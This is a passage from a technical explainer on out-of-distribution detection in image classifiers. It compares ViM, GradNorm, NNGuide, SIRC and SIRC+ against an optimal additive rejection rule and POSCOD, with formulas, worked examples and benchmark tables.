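Two terms with matched averages can still influence a ranking very unequally, because a term's influence depends on how much it varies between inputs. CORE's standardised sum deals with this by dividing each score by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues nevertheless got their best overall results with c unchanged when they tested multiplying it by various factors. They found it easy to tune c for one type of OOD image but hard to improve the results on all types at once.

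The sum also detected OOD inputs better than either part alone. On the Big Transfer network, ViM's average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 90.9%, compared with 78.5% for energy and 84.1% for the residual. On a vision transformer, it was 96.2%, compared with 94.9% for energy and 92.9% for the residual.

### Where the residual helps and where it hurts

Xia and Bouganis got much less even results with their 200-class ResNet-50. The table gives FPR@95 against correctly classified ID images, in percent. Its rows list the datasets from highest to lowest AUROC for the residual alone.

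| OOD images | MSP | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.8 | 29.1 | 0.3 |
| Textures | 36.6 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Images chosen to fool a ResNet | 59.8 | 61.9 | 46.2 |
| Varied photographs | 43.6 | 46.3 | 43.8 |
| Satellite images | 23.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Microscope images of colorectal cancer | 30.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Everyday objects | 42.7 | 38.6 | 54.7 |
| Classes close to the known ones | 59.7 | 68.7 | 80.3 |
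| Wild species (iNaturalist) | 33.2 | 31.7 | 57.0 |
| Colonoscopy video frames | 26.5 | 14.2 | 44.6 |
| Average | 41.3 | 32.6 | 35.7 |

ViM beats energy on the first four datasets and loses on the other six. It rejects nearly all the noise images, while energy accepts 29% of them, but it accepts 57% of the iNaturalist images, while energy accepts 32%. This 25-point gap on iNaturalist is far larger than the variation between training runs, for which two standard deviations were 8.5 points for ViM and 2.8 for energy.

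The residual causes this because, on this network, iNaturalist images usually have shorter residuals than correctly classified ID images. Subtracting c·r(z) therefore lowers the scores of correct images more than those of novel ones. The sum gives the residual the same weight even when it ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The problem is worse on MobileNetV2, where ViM's FPR@95 on iNaturalist is 81.7%, against 44.3% for energy.

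But ViM can also help on photographs of wild species. On the networks Wang and colleagues tested, adding the residual to energy lowered the FPR@95 on iNaturalist from 75.0% to 55.7% on Big Transfer and from 6.2% to 2.6% on the vision transformer. (Their threshold keeps 95% of all ID images, including misclassified ones.) They noticed that ViM gained less on datasets with short residuals. On Big Transfer, the average residual was 4.65 for iNaturalist and 8.16 for textures. A practitioner would need to know both the network and the kind of novelty to predict whether ViM will help, and the kind of novelty is usually unknown before deployment.

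### GradNorm: a product in the form of a gradient

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed a score called GradNorm, which at first seems to use neither features nor probabilities. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the K classes and the softmax output:

D = log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ vₖ − log K

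The gradient of D lists how fast D changes with each weight of the network. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of the entries for only the last layer's weights, W, and an input with a large total counts as familiar.

This total has a simple form. The derivative of D with respect to the logit vₖ is πₖ − 1/K. The weight in row k and column i of W affects only vₖ, where it multiplies the activation zᵢ, so the derivative with respect to that weight is (πₖ − 1/K)zᵢ. Summing the absolute values over all rows and columns gives

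Σₖ Σᵢ |πₖ − 1/K| · |zᵢ| = ‖z‖₁ · Σₖ |πₖ − 1/K|

GradNorm multiplies the L1 norm of the features by a softmax score that measures how far the softmax output is from uniform. It can be computed without taking any gradients.

Huang and colleagues derived this result and tested the factors separately on a Big Transfer network with four OOD datasets. The average AUROC was 74.7% for the norm, 81.7% for the softmax factor and 86.3% for the product. Using the gradients of every layer, which do not reduce to this product, gave only 81.1%. Multiplying helped on this network, but it does not help on every network. On Xia and Bouganis's DenseNet-121, where the norm is a poor novelty score, GradNorm's average AUROC on OOD images was 76.8%, well below MSP's 91.9%.

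### Multiplying by similarity to the training data

NNGuide replaces the norm with a comparison to stored training features. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that classifier scores are good at spotting inputs between two known classes but overconfident far from all of them, while neighbour distances have the opposite strengths. They multiply the energy of a new input by a guidance term:

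G(z) = (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z)

Here zᵢ is a stored training vector and sᵢ is its energy. The sum covers the k stored vectors with the largest sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z). A stored vector with an energy of 10 and a cosine of 0.7 contributes 7.0, while one with an energy of 6 and a cosine of 0.9 contributes 5.4, so the higher-confidence vector counts as the nearer neighbour even though its angle to z is wider. Park and colleagues used k = 10 and stored 1% of the training set.

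NNGuide was tested on four networks with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, over five out-of-distribution datasets, counting every in-distribution image as one the classifier should accept.

| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | ViT-B/16 | RegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.4 | 79.5 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Energy | 90.8 | 68.9 | 89.0 | 93.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.2 | 75.2 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
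| ViM | 93.0 | 73.6 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| GradNorm | 93.0 | 65.3 | 89.3 | 63.0 |
| NNGuide | 92.9 | 81.3 | 92.1 | 95.9 |

NNGuide, a product of scores, improves on both energy and nearest-neighbour distance everywhere. GradNorm, also a product, matches the best score on ResNet-50 but falls 30 points behind energy on RegNet. This difference suggests that the choice of factors matters at least as much as the decision to multiply them.

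Park and colleagues also prove that NNGuide gives a low score to inputs far from the training data, but the proof's condition is almost impossible to meet. After all vectors are scaled to length one, the new vector must be at least 2 away from every stored one. That is the maximum distance between two such vectors, reached only when they point in exactly opposite directions, so every stored vector would have to point the same way. Otherwise, high energy can still make up for low similarity. If the neighbours' energies are equal, an energy of 30 with a cosine of 0.3 gives the same score as an energy of 10 with a cosine of 0.9.

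The arbitrary zero also affects NNGuide, because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax. Suppose one input has an energy of 10 and a cosine of 0.5, and another has an energy of 5 and a cosine of 0.9. If all stored vectors have the same energy, that shared energy doesn't affect the ranking, so we can compare the products of each input's energy and cosine, which are 5.0 and 4.5. Adding 10 to every entry of the bias b raises every energy by 10, and the products become 10.0 and 13.5, which reverses the ranking. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore rank the same inputs differently under NNGuide.

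### Multiplying softmax by an inverse distance

Other rules keep the softmax probability as the confidence part. Kim, Ke and Liu (2022), in *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, did this in a system called MORE, which learns new classes in stages. Each stage, or task, gets its own final layer and its own softmax. This creates a problem when the system chooses between tasks, because a layer that knows only cats and dogs may be confident that a duck is a dog. MORE therefore multiplies each task's probabilities by

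s(z) = 20 / (Mahalanobis distance to the task's nearest class mean)

The largest product over all tasks gives both the predicted class and the score for novelty detection. The factor of 20 affects neither, since it multiplies every output equally. The inverse distance has a strong effect. An input with an MSP of 0.5 at a distance of 5 scores 2.0, while one with an MSP of 0.9 at a distance of 10 scores only 1.8.

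Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured the coefficient's effect in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their system, BUILD, has the same structure as MORE but trains without stored images from earlier tasks. The novel inputs came from classes the system had not yet learned. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over the stages of training.

| Setting | Softmax | Softmax × coefficient | Energy | Energy × coefficient |
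|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 92.09 | 84.49 | 87.93 | 90.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 79.29 | 79.51 | 79.39 | 81.02 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 78.21 | 75.06 | 75.32 | 78.35 |

The same coefficient improved the energy score in all three settings but made the softmax score worse in two of them. With softmax, it still helped the system choose the right task, which raised final accuracy on the known classes from 62.9% to 71.5% with 10 tasks and from 59.4% to 66.9% with 20, although accuracy fell by two points on CIFAR-10. A factor that helps to pick the class can therefore worsen the score used to decide whether to abstain.

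### Is the rule to blame, or the energy score?

Neither Park and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues measured how well their multiplied scores separate in-distribution (ID) errors from correct predictions. Xia and Bouganis did so for ViM and GradNorm. Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the FPR@95 for ID errors, in percent.

| Network | MSP | Energy | ViM | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.41 / 52.13 | 82.05 / 69.79 | 80.62 / 78.13 | 60.17 / 87.88 |
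| MobileNetV2 | 89.63 / 55.10 | 81.86 / 68.01 | 80.20 / 74.37 | 65.27 / 85.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.31 / 51.83 | 82.12 / 66.57 | 76.63 / 84.78 | 50.18 / 95.19 |

ViM is much worse than MSP at finding ID errors, mostly because it replaces MSP with energy and only partly because it adds the residual. On ResNet-50, ViM's AUROC is 9.8 points below MSP's. Replacing MSP with energy accounts for 8.4 of those points, and adding the residual accounts for the other 1.4. The switch to energy also accounts for most of the loss on the other two networks.

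The residual does more harm at the 95% threshold. On ResNet-50, switching to energy lets through 17.7 more of every 100 ID errors, and adding the residual lets through another 8.3. On DenseNet-121, the switch lets through 14.7 more and the residual another 18.2. One likely reason is that some correctly classified images have unusually long residuals, as Xia and Bouganis found on ResNet-50. ViM ranks these images at the bottom, so keeping 95% of the correct predictions requires a lower threshold, which also lets through more errors.

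Dividing the harm this way assumes that the residual would be as harmful when combined with MSP as it is when combined with energy. Adding the residual to MSP with a fixed weight would test this directly, but Xia and Bouganis evaluated no such score. The three invented inputs show that such a sum can reorder ID inputs badly, but they don't show how often this would happen on real images.

GradNorm's poor results also have more than one cause. Its softmax factor barely falls when the classifier is unsure between two known classes. With 200 classes, it is 1.99 when one class has all the probability and 1.98 when two classes have half each, so a feature norm just over 0.5% larger is enough to rank the second input above the first. With MSP as the softmax factor, the norm would have to be more than twice as large. GradNorm's ranking of ID errors therefore depends heavily on the norm, which performs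 near or below chance at that task. Multiplying the norm by MSP instead might do considerably less harm.

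## How does the Softmax Information Retaining Combination work?

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to leave the softmax ranking almost unchanged unless the secondary score is unusually low. If the two scores are simply added or multiplied, the secondary score can reorder every input, including the familiar ones that softmax confidence already ranks well.

### Four assumptions about the two scores

The rule rests on these assumptions:

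- The primary score S₁ is higher for correct predictions than for ID errors and OOD inputs.
- S₁ has a maximum value, S₁max.
- The secondary score S₂ is poor at separating ID errors from correct predictions, but it is lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs.
- S₂ helps to separate OOD inputs from ID inputs even after S₁ has been taken into account.

The maximum exists by definition, since it is 1 for MSP and 0 for negative entropy. The other assumptions depend on the network and the inputs it receives, so they can fail.

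Training with cross-entropy explains why S₁ should be lower for ID errors, but not why it should be lower for OOD inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers a reason. The last hidden layer of a deep network responds to patterns that distinguish the training classes, and a novel input rarely contains those patterns in the usual combinations. Its activations therefore tend to be smaller, which narrows the gaps between the logits and lowers the MSP. To test this, Pearce and colleagues gave a network trained on handwritten digits about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence all had some resemblance to digits. Some novel inputs still receive high confidence, however.

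The assumption about S₂ and ID errors holds well for the feature norm and the residual. The nearest-neighbour distance departs from it, but harmlessly, because it tends to rank mistakes lower. Xia and Bouganis trained simple linear classifiers to recognise ID errors from MSP and the residual together. The residual helped slightly on ResNet-50 and not at all on DenseNet-121, so they advise choosing S₂ solely by how well it detects novelty. Practitioners can use labelled validation images to check how S₂ behaves on ID errors, but not on unknown OOD inputs.

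Pearce and colleagues' experiments also support the assumption that features add information. They trained ResNet-18 on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 92.6% for a density model fitted to the features. They attribute the density model's 7.4-point gap from 100% to OOD images whose features overlap with those of training images. If that is right, no secondary score computed from z can detect those images, however it is combined with the softmax.

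### The formula and its two factors

SIRC computes the combined score as

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The constants a and b are settings. The formula is easier to follow without its minus sign, as a penalty that is never negative. The system rejects an input when its penalty exceeds a chosen limit.

The softmax factor, S₁max − S₁, measures how far the primary score is below its maximum. With MSP, it is 1 − MSP, the total probability the softmax assigns to the other classes. With negative entropy, it is the entropy.

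The novelty factor, 1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)), multiplies that shortfall. It is close to 1 when S₂ is far above a, exactly 2 when S₂ equals a, and grows exponentially as S₂ falls further. The constant b controls how quickly it grows.

Because the novelty factor never drops below 1, a high S₂ cannot compensate for low softmax confidence. It can at most remove the small penalty that an average S₂ adds. This protects SIRC when a secondary score tends to be higher for novel inputs than for familiar ones, as the residual is with iNaturalist images on ResNet-50. Most of those images have a novelty factor near 1, so their ranking is close to that of S₁ alone.

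Taking logarithms leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the product into a sum:

C = −log(S₁max − S₁) − log(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

Unlike ViM and CORE, SIRC applies a nonlinear transformation to both scores before adding them. The softmax term rises more steeply as MSP approaches its maximum. Raising MSP from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.20 to the combined score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.30. SIRC therefore preserves differences between high-confidence predictions that a plain product of MSP and S₂ nearly loses.

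The novelty term bends the other way. Higham (2021), in *What Is the Log-Sum-Exp Function?*, gives bounds that make its shape clear:

max(t, 0) ≤ log(1 + exp(t)) ≤ max(t, 0) + log 2

Here t = b(a − S₂). When S₂ is well above a, the term is almost zero. When S₂ is well below a, the term grows by about b for every unit that S₂ falls. The curve joins these two straight lines smoothly and is never more than log 2 (about 0.69) above them.

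To see the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, set the penalty equal to a limit τ and solve for S₁:

S₁ = S₁max − τ / (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

With S₁ on the horizontal axis and S₂ on the vertical axis, the decision boundary is a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. At high S₂ it is almost a vertical line at S₁max − τ, the boundary that S₁ alone would give. As S₂ falls, the curve bends towards S₁max, so an input needs more softmax confidence to pass. The curve is halfway between S₁max − τ and S₁max when S₂ = a. Changing a moves the curve up or down, and increasing b makes the bend sharper.

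### Default settings from familiar data

Xia and Bouganis set a and b from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S₂ on ID data:

a = μ − 3σ, b = 1/σ

If u is the number of standard deviations by which S₂ lies above its ID mean, the novelty factor becomes

1 + exp(−(u + 3))

These settings need no OOD data because they define "unusually low" only relative to familiar inputs. They also need no labels, unless S₂ uses them. Xia and Bouganis computed μ and σ from the whole training set of about 249,000 images for their 200-class networks, and from a random sample of 250,000 images for their 1,000-class networks.

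Because SIRC measures S₂ in standard deviations from the mean, it also doesn't depend on where the zero of S₂ lies, as a plain product does. Adding 100 to every secondary score, or doubling them all, changes μ and σ to match, so SIRC's ranking stays the same. A nonlinear transformation does change the ranking, even if it preserves the order of S₂ itself. For example, suppose ID distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A distance of 16 is then 6 standard deviations from the mean and has a novelty factor of 21. If all the distances are squared, the same input is 7.7 standard deviations from the mean and has a factor of 114.

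Setting a three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ works best when few ID inputs score below a. If S₂ is normally distributed on ID data, only about 0.13% of ID inputs do, but with other distributions the share can be as high as 10%. On ResNet-50, the residual score falls below a for more ID inputs than a normal distribution would predict.

Practitioners can stay closer to the softmax ranking by lowering a and raising b. With a = μ − 5σ and b = 2/σ, the novelty factor is 1.02 at three standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2 under the default settings. At six below, it is 8.4 instead of 21. The two settings give the same factor at seven below, and beyond that the alternative penalizes novelty more heavily.

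ID data alone is not enough to determine which setting is better overall, because labelled ID images can be used to measure how much S₂ disturbs the ranking of mistakes, but not how many novel inputs it would catch. If S₂ is unrelated to correctness, tuning on ID errors alone would keep lowering a until S₂ had no effect. Xia and Bouganis therefore mention synthetic OOD images as another way to tune the settings.

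In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) tested SIRC on other networks with its default formulas, using MSP as the primary score and the L1 norm as the secondary one. On a CLIP model, which matches images to text descriptions, SIRC was much worse than MSP alone at ranking mistakes, so the defaults still need to be checked on each network.

### A worked example

An input with an MSP of 0.90 has a softmax factor of 0.10. The table shows how its penalty changes with S₂ under the default settings. The last column gives the lowest MSP that passes when the penalty limit is 0.200.

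| S₂, in standard deviations from the ID mean | Novelty factor | Penalty at MSP 0.90 | MSP needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.007 | 0.101 | 0.801 |
| 0 | 1.050 | 0.105 | 0.809 |
| −1 | 1.135 | 0.114 | 0.824 |
| −2 | 1.368 | 0.137 | 0.854 |
| −3 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| −4 | 3.718 | 0.372 | 0.946 |
| −5 | 8.389 | 0.839 | 0.976 |
| −6 | 21.086 | 2.109 | 0.991 |

An input with an MSP of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.105 when its S₂ is average. If its S₂ is three standard deviations below average, the penalty rises to 0.200, and the input ranks level with one that has an MSP of 0.81 and an average S₂. At six standard deviations below average, the penalty is 2.1. The input then ranks below every input with an average S₂, because their penalties never exceed 1.05, even when their MSP is close to zero.

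SIRC is still slightly sensitive to S₂ near the ID mean, where a fall of one standard deviation raises the penalty by 5% to 8%. That can reverse the ranking of two ID inputs with similar softmax scores. For example, an input with an MSP of 0.900 and an S₂ one standard deviation below average has a penalty of 0.114. An input with an MSP of 0.895 and an average S₂ has a penalty of 0.110, so it ranks higher despite its lower confidence. SIRC therefore retains nearly all of the softmax information. Xia and Bouganis expect the small loss to make ID error detection slightly worse, and they do not design the rule to improve it.

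SIRC can also correctly rank the three invented inputs that neither the sum nor the product could. Their (S₁, S₂) scores are (0.80, 10) for the correct prediction, (0.98, 4) for the confident OOD input and (0.65, 16) for the ID error. If S₂ has an ID mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 1.5, their penalties are 0.274, 0.422 and 0.352 respectively, so a limit of 0.3 accepts only the correct prediction. But if the standard deviation is 2, the OOD input's penalty falls to 0.110 and it ranks first, because its S₂ is then only 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, which is not enough to outweigh an MSP of 0.98.

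### When extreme confidence shields a novel input

The softmax factor can become so small that even a very low S₂ has little effect. With an MSP of 0.999999, the softmax factor is one millionth, so the novelty factor must reach 200,000 to bring the penalty to 0.200. Solving

1 + exp(−(u + 3)) = 200,000

gives u = −15.2. The secondary score must fall about 15 standard deviations below average before this input ranks level with one that has an MSP of 0.81 and an average S₂. At an MSP of 0.99, it would need to fall only 5.9. Each tenfold reduction in 1 − MSP adds about 2.3 standard deviations to the required fall.

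Some secondary scores cannot fall that far. The L1 norm, for example, is never negative. If its ID mean is five times its standard deviation, u cannot fall below −5 and the novelty factor cannot exceed 8.4. With a limit of 0.200 on the penalty, every input with an MSP above 0.976 then passes, whatever its norm. In practice, a very small norm should rarely occur with such a high MSP, because it usually lowers the MSP too. A long residual or a large nearest-neighbour distance can more easily occur with high confidence.

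Using entropy instead of MSP as the primary score helps only a little. An input with an MSP of 0.999999 gets the same penalty as one with an MSP of 0.90 and an S₂ three standard deviations below average only if its own S₂ is far lower. It must be 13.7 standard deviations below average with entropy as the primary score, compared with 15.2 with MSP. The entropy figure assumes that all the probability outside the top class goes to one other class.

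The worst case is an MSP of exactly 1, which makes the softmax factor, and therefore the penalty, zero for every value of S₂. Pearce and colleagues call this softmax saturation, where rounding gives some training and OOD inputs the same maximum probability and their order is lost. Under SIRC, saturated inputs also tie for the top rank whatever their secondary scores, so a threshold that rejects one of them rejects every input.

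Pearce and colleagues rarely saw saturation in their experiments. To counter it, they multiplied the logits by 0.1 before computing the entropy. This did not change average AUROC on ResNet-18 but raised it by 0.3 points on a pretrained EfficientNet, with the largest gain, 0.8 points, on photographs of bean leaves. The same rescaling would give S₂ more influence in SIRC. In a two-class problem, it turns an MSP of 0.999999 into 0.80. But with more than two classes, it can change the order of ID inputs, which may make mistakes harder to detect.

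### Several secondary scores in SIRC+

Because each secondary score misses some kinds of novelty, Xia and Bouganis extended the rule to SIRC+, which includes a novelty factor for each secondary score S₂, S₃, …, S_M:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · Πₘ (1 + exp(−bₘ(Sₘ − aₘ)))

Each secondary score has its own a and b, computed from that score's mean and standard deviation on ID data. In logarithmic form, SIRC+ subtracts one novelty term for each score. Xia and Bouganis combine the L1 norm, the residual and the nearest-neighbour distance this way.

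One novelty score can be enough to flag an input that the others miss, because no novelty factor can fall below 1. Suppose an input has an MSP of 0.90 and its nearest-neighbour score is six standard deviations below average, while the other two scores are three above. The penalty is 2.1, almost what the nearest-neighbour score alone would give. Adding the three standardised scores instead would give zero, and the input would look average.

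On colonoscopy frames, the residual fails with ResNet-50, but the nearest-neighbour distance is still useful. On the varied photographs of OpenImage-O, both scores help. When Xia and Bouganis compared images with similar residuals, the OOD images still tended to lie further from their nearest neighbours than the ID images did.

When several scores are low, SIRC+ multiplies their factors, so three scores that are each three standard deviations below average give a combined factor of 8, compared with 2 for one such score. Multiplying is reasonable if the scores provide separate evidence, but SIRC+ does not correct for overlap. Including the same score twice would square its factor without adding any information. Using both the residual and the Mahalanobis distance could have nearly the same effect, because they performed so similarly.

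Adding secondary scores also increases the small disturbances to the ID ranking. Take two ID inputs, one with an MSP of 0.900 and secondary scores one standard deviation below average, the other with an MSP of 0.865 and secondary scores one standard deviation above average. With a single secondary score, their penalties are 0.114 and 0.137, so the more confident input still ranks higher. With three, the penalties are 0.146 and 0.143, and the order reverses. If secondary scores are only weakly related to correctness, each extra one adds mostly noise to the ranking of ID inputs. Xia and Bouganis expect this problem to grow with the number of scores, but judge the wider coverage of novelty to be worth it.

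### Computing the score and choosing a threshold

Most of the work happens before deployment. In their published code, Xia and Bouganis fit the SIRC parameters with one script and save the logits and features of the test images with another, and each needs to run only once. A separate script then computes the scores from the saved files, so comparing different scores doesn't require running the network again.

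The exponential can exceed the largest number that the computer can store. With the default settings, this happens when S₂ is about 92 standard deviations below average in 32-bit arithmetic, but at only about 14 below in 16-bit arithmetic. Xia and Bouganis avoid the problem by using the logarithmic form and PyTorch's `logaddexp` function, which computes log(exp(x) + exp(y)) safely. Setting x = 0 and y = −b(S₂ − a) gives the novelty term. The same calculation is possible by hand with the identity

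log(1 + exp(t)) = max(t, 0) + log(1 + exp(−|t|))

where the remaining exponential is never larger than 1.

The softmax term needs similar care. In 32-bit arithmetic, MSP rounds to exactly 1 when the other classes share less than about 3 parts in 100 million of the probability, and the logarithm of 1 − MSP is then minus infinity. Computing it from the logits avoids this rounding:

log(1 − MSP) = log Σₖ≠ŷ exp(vₖ) − log Σₖ exp(vₖ)

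The first sum leaves out the predicted class ŷ. This restores the order of saturated inputs and gives S₂ some influence over them, although they are still rejected only if S₂ is very low.

To set the threshold, a practitioner computes C for a labelled set of ID validation images, keeps only the images that the network classifies correctly, and picks the value that 95% of their scores reach or exceed. For example, ImageNet-200 has 9,562 validation images. If ResNet-50 mislabels 19% of them, as it does on the test set, about 7,700 remain, and the threshold falls just above the lowest 390 or so scores.

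The validation images should be separate from the training images. A network is usually more confident on images it has trained on, so using them would make the threshold too strict. The practitioner must also recompute the threshold after changing S₁, a, b or the set of secondary scores, since each of these affects the scale of C.

A threshold chosen this way controls the share of correct predictions that are accepted, but not the error rate among accepted inputs, which also depends on how many OOD inputs arrive. Covariate shift can also push that share below the intended 95%, for example when blur or poor lighting lowers S₂ on photographs of known classes.

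## Is SIRC the right shape for an ideal rejection rule?

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that the best rejection rule adds the risk of an ID error to a measure of novelty. SIRC multiplies the two, so it has the wrong shape for a system with perfect information about both. But multiplying has advantages when novelty scores are far from perfect, as real ones are.

### The best rule adds two risks

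The theorem uses two quantities for each input x. The first, r(x), is the chance that the classifier mislabels x if x is ID. The second, g(x), is the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of ID inputs there. If g(x) is 3, inputs like x are three times as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs.

Suppose the system must accept at least a share q of all ID inputs. Subject to that, it should minimise

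β · (error rate among accepted ID inputs) + (1 − β) · (share of OOD inputs accepted)

where β is again the penalty for an accepted ID error. The best rule accepts x when

r(x) + c·g(x) ≤ λ, with c = q(1 − β)/β

The threshold λ is the value at which the rule accepts the required share. With q = 0.95, the weight c is 0.95 at β = 0.5 and 3.8 at β = 0.2, which penalizes OOD inputs more heavily.

The problem resembles filling a quota of ID inputs with the smallest total penalty. Accepting every input of a certain kind brings in some ID inputs, which count towards the quota, but also some ID errors and OOD inputs, which incur penalties. For each ID input gained, the penalty for errors is proportional to r and the penalty for OOD inputs is proportional to g. The two penalties add because no input can be both an ID error and an OOD input. The best way to fill the quota is to start with the kinds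 that have the lowest total penalty per ID input.

The theorem holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, and c does not depend on how many OOD inputs arrive. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives the same linear form for a system that may reject only a fixed share of all inputs, but there the weight depends on the mix of inputs.

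### SIRC lets confidence discount novelty

With MSP as the primary score, SIRC's softmax factor, 1 − MSP, is an estimate of r. Writing h for exp(−b(S₂ − a)), the penalty becomes

r(1 + h) = r + r·h

The linear rule would use r + c·h. SIRC replaces the constant c with each input's r, so the same novelty signal counts for less when the classifier is more confident.

Suppose an input has r = 0.001 and h = 50, and c = 1. SIRC gives it a penalty of 0.051, which is below ordinary thresholds such as the limit of 0.200 used earlier, so the input is accepted. The linear rule gives it 50.001 and rejects it. If h were the density ratio, such inputs would be 50 times as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs, and accepting them would be a serious mistake.

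This comparison assumes that h is a density ratio. Xia and Bouganis set a and b without any OOD data, so the size of h isn't calibrated to the density of OOD inputs. Under their default settings, an h of 50 means only that S₂ is 6.9 standard deviations below its ID mean. The input could be novel or a familiar one with odd features.

The exponential is still a sensible form for a density ratio. Suppose S₂ is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and its OOD mean is d standard deviations below its ID mean. For an input u standard deviations above the ID mean, the ratio is

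g = exp(−d(u + d/2))

The default h, exp(−(u + 3)), is proportional to this ratio only when d = 1, and even then it is about a twelfth of the ratio. With d = 3, an input three standard deviations below the ID mean has a true ratio of 90 but an h of 1.

### When multiplying is the better choice

For a rule that uses only MSP and S₂, the theorem should be applied to that pair of scores, so g becomes their joint density ratio. MSP is itself evidence about novelty, because OOD inputs tend to receive high confidence less often than ID inputs.

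Suppose that MSP and S₂ are independent within each group, and that S₂ adds nothing about ID errors. The ratio for the pair is then the ratio for MSP times the ratio for S₂. If the first is proportional to r and the second to h, the ideal score is

r + k·r·h

for some constant k. This is exactly SIRC's form, since a change in a can absorb k. With k = 1, the input above has a ratio of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 for the pair, so its ideal score is 0.051, the same as its SIRC penalty.

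Real networks are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, but the conditions explain how SIRC can be reasonable despite the theorem. The theorem's g already includes all the evidence in the input, including whatever made the classifier confident, so the rule should not use confidence to discount g again. A residual or a feature norm omits most of that evidence.

Multiplying by r also limits the damage when S₂ is misleading. If a familiar input wrongly gets an h of 50, its SIRC penalty rises by 0.05 at r = 0.001 and by 5 at r = 0.1. The error therefore affects confident predictions least, and most of those are correct. The linear rule with c = 1 adds 50 in both cases.

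### Learning the density ratio from deployment data

Franc and colleagues tested both shapes on a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 45,000 ID images and five OOD datasets. Two of the datasets, SSB-Hard and NINCO, contain classes close to the known ones. For each dataset, they first estimated g by training a logistic regression on the network's features to tell ID images from half of the OOD images, then tested on the other half. Practitioners can rarely estimate g this way because they seldom have samples of the OOD data they will face.

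Their practical method, POSCOD, needs no labelled OOD images. It uses a labelled ID sample and an unlabelled mix of ID and OOD inputs recorded during deployment. A small classifier learns to tell which sample an input came from. Inputs that are more common in the deployment sample than in the ID sample are probably OOD, and the classifier's odds can be converted into g.

An ordinary logistic regression is the wrong model for this task, because a familiar input could have come from either sample. If the samples are equal in size and half the deployment inputs are OOD, even a perfectly familiar input has only a two-thirds chance of coming from the ID sample. POSCOD therefore adds a constant to the usual sigmoid:

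P(ID sample | x) = 1 / (1 + |a| + exp(θ·z + θ₀))

Here a is a learned constant, unrelated to SIRC's a, and θ and θ₀ are the learned weights and offset. The fitted |a| sets the upper limit on the probability and gives an estimate of the OOD share. In the example, |a| is 0.5, so an input with a 40% chance of coming from the ID sample has a density ratio of 2. The model is exact if the ID and OOD features are both normally distributed with the same covariance.

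The table gives the area, in percent, under the curve of penalised risk against the share of ID inputs accepted, at β = 0.5. Lower is better. "Default" settings come from the theorem's formula for c, or from Xia and Bouganis's formulas for a and b. "Tuned" settings are those that did best on the test images, which no practitioner could know in advance.

| Source of g | Rule | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
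|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MSP | 17.43 | 13.50 | 9.27 | 12.26 | 11.05 |
| OOD images | SIRC, default | 13.24 | 10.94 | 6.38 | 10.49 | 8.59 |
| OOD images | Linear, default | 6.10 | 8.05 | 4.35 | 4.48 | 7.38 |
| OOD images | SIRC, tuned | 6.59 | 6.61 | 4.78 | 7.45 | 6.21 |
| OOD images | Linear, tuned | 5.88 | 6.67 | 4.04 | 4.23 | 5.82 |
| POSCOD | SIRC, default | 14.28 | 12.67 | 8.03 | 10.51 | 9.75 |
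| POSCOD | Linear, default | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

With default settings, the linear rule outperforms SIRC on every dataset, often by a wide margin, but tuning removes most of the gap. On SSB-Hard the gap shrinks from 7.1 points to 0.7, and on NINCO SIRC moves slightly ahead. A large difference remains only on textures. Most of SIRC's shortfall here therefore comes from its default settings rather than its shape.

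How the ratio g enters SIRC also matters. Franc and colleagues used −g as the secondary score, which makes h grow exponentially with g. Using −log g would have made h a power of g, which is closer to what the theory suggests. When they estimated g with an ordinary sigmoid instead of POSCOD's corrected one, default SIRC improved from 8.02% to 4.34% on iNaturalist and beat the linear rule, which scored 5.15%.

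POSCOD's advantage depends on the costs and on the deployment sample. When an accepted ID error cost nine times as much as an accepted OOD input, the two rules were level on SSB-Hard, at 8.43% for SIRC and 8.44% for the linear rule. With the costs reversed, SIRC scored 20.13% and the linear rule 9.97%. When OOD images made up only 10% of the unlabelled sample, the linear rule's lead on SSB-Hard almost disappeared, at 17.20% against 17.36%. (Those last two figures may be optimistic, because the results for an even mix in the same test match the tuned ones.)

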